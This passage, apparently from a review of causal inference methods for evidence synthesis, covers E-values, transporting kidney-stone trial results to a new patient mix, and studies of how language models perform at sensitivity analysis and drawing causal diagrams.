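and for a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes 1/RR. The adjusted success rates for the stones have a ratio of 83.3/77.9 = 1.07, which gives an E-value of 1.34. A confounder such as frailty could therefore account for surgery's whole lead if it were associated with both treatment and success by a risk ratio of 1.34, over and above stone size. That is a modest association. The choice of outcome matters too, because the same data expressed as failure rates give an E-value of 1.97.

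The four models that suggested hidden confounders in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* also calculated 11 E-values from the same studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got them all right, and DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. A line of code would have avoided DeepSeek's errors. Judging whether a sufficiently strong confounder is likely takes medical knowledge, and the models sometimes disagreed about this. For an E-value of 1.32 in a study of back pain, Claude answered that confounding was "highly likely" to explain the result, while the others answered "possibly". DeepSeek answered "possibly" in all 11 cases, so its answers didn't distinguish strong results from weak ones.

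Experts can catch errors that can't be detected from the data. In Ahsen and colleagues' study, three clinicians rated each arrow without knowing who had drawn it. The models' arrows averaged 2.37 out of 3 for plausibility and the human teams' averaged 2.38. But o3's diagram had the lowest average, even though its estimates matched the trial best. One possible reason is that the clinicians rated only the arrows in each diagram, so omitting a confounder did not lower a diagram's score. A better review would also have clinicians judge the pairs of variables with no arrow between them.

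Reviewers can work faster if the evidence is in front of them. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* describes a hospital project in which the model must quote the patient's chart in its output. The equivalent for a literature review would be a quotation from a study beside each arrow in the causal diagram.

### Applying the results to different patients

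Even a correct estimate may not apply to the patients a reader treats. Transportability concerns whether an effect found in one population holds in another, and how to convert it if the populations differ. This matters in evidence synthesis because studies usually recruit different kinds of people from those a guideline will cover.

The pooled estimate from a standard meta-analysis describes a mix of participants that may not resemble any clinic's patients. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) makes this criticism and gives conditions for extending results from several trials to one chosen population.

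Suppose a clinic wants to use the kidney stone results, but 80% of its patients have large stones, compared with 49% in the original data. If P\* refers to the clinic, the calculation is

P\*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | do(*X*), *z*) P\*(*z*),

where *z* is stone size. This keeps the success rates for each size and replaces only the mix of patients:

surgery: 0.931 × 0.20 + 0.730 × 0.80 = 77.0%

percutaneous removal: 0.867 × 0.20 + 0.688 × 0.80 = 72.3%.

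The key assumption is that, for stones of a given size class, each treatment succeeds as often at the clinic as it did in the original study. That could be false if the clinic's large stones are larger than the study's, its surgeons have different skills, or equipment has improved since 1986. The calculation also assumes, as before, that stone size was the only confounder.

Surgery's lead shrinks only from 5.4 to 4.7 points, because surgery is ahead by similar amounts for small and large stones. If one procedure had been better for small stones and the other for large stones, the recommendation could have depended on the mix of patients.

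This method needs results for each type of patient, but published trials often report only averages. *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis* (Rott, Bronfort and colleagues, 2023) used individual participants' data to apply transport methods to two real data sets. The results suggest that traditional pooling works well when the effect varies little between patients, and that transport methods help most when it varies with characteristics that the trials recorded. Reweighting the dementia trials on the programme features that Lu and colleagues examined would not help, because those features did not explain why results differed between trials.

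### Where researchers have tested these methods

| Method | Test data |
|---|---|
| Models writing analysis code (CausalPitfalls) | Simulated data |
| Programs checking proposed adjustment sets | Benchmark diagrams, and texts generated from diagrams |
| Models specifying a study design | Data from single studies, mostly in political science, and textbook examples |
| Tested notebook run by a model | Simulated data, one job-training study and Netflix's own data |
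| Model-drawn diagram with program check and estimate | One hospital data set |
| Language model trained on the COVID-19 network | Two surveys |
| Weighted candidate diagrams (CausalGuard) | Five benchmark data sets |
| Models calculating E-values | Four published observational studies |
| Transport of trial results | Two real meta-analysis data sets |

Only the transport methods have been tested on real evidence syntheses, and that test did not involve a language model. Sawarni and colleagues note that developers usually evaluate causal-inference agents on internal or synthetic tasks. Most of these programs also need a row of data for each patient, but a reviewer usually has only the published results.
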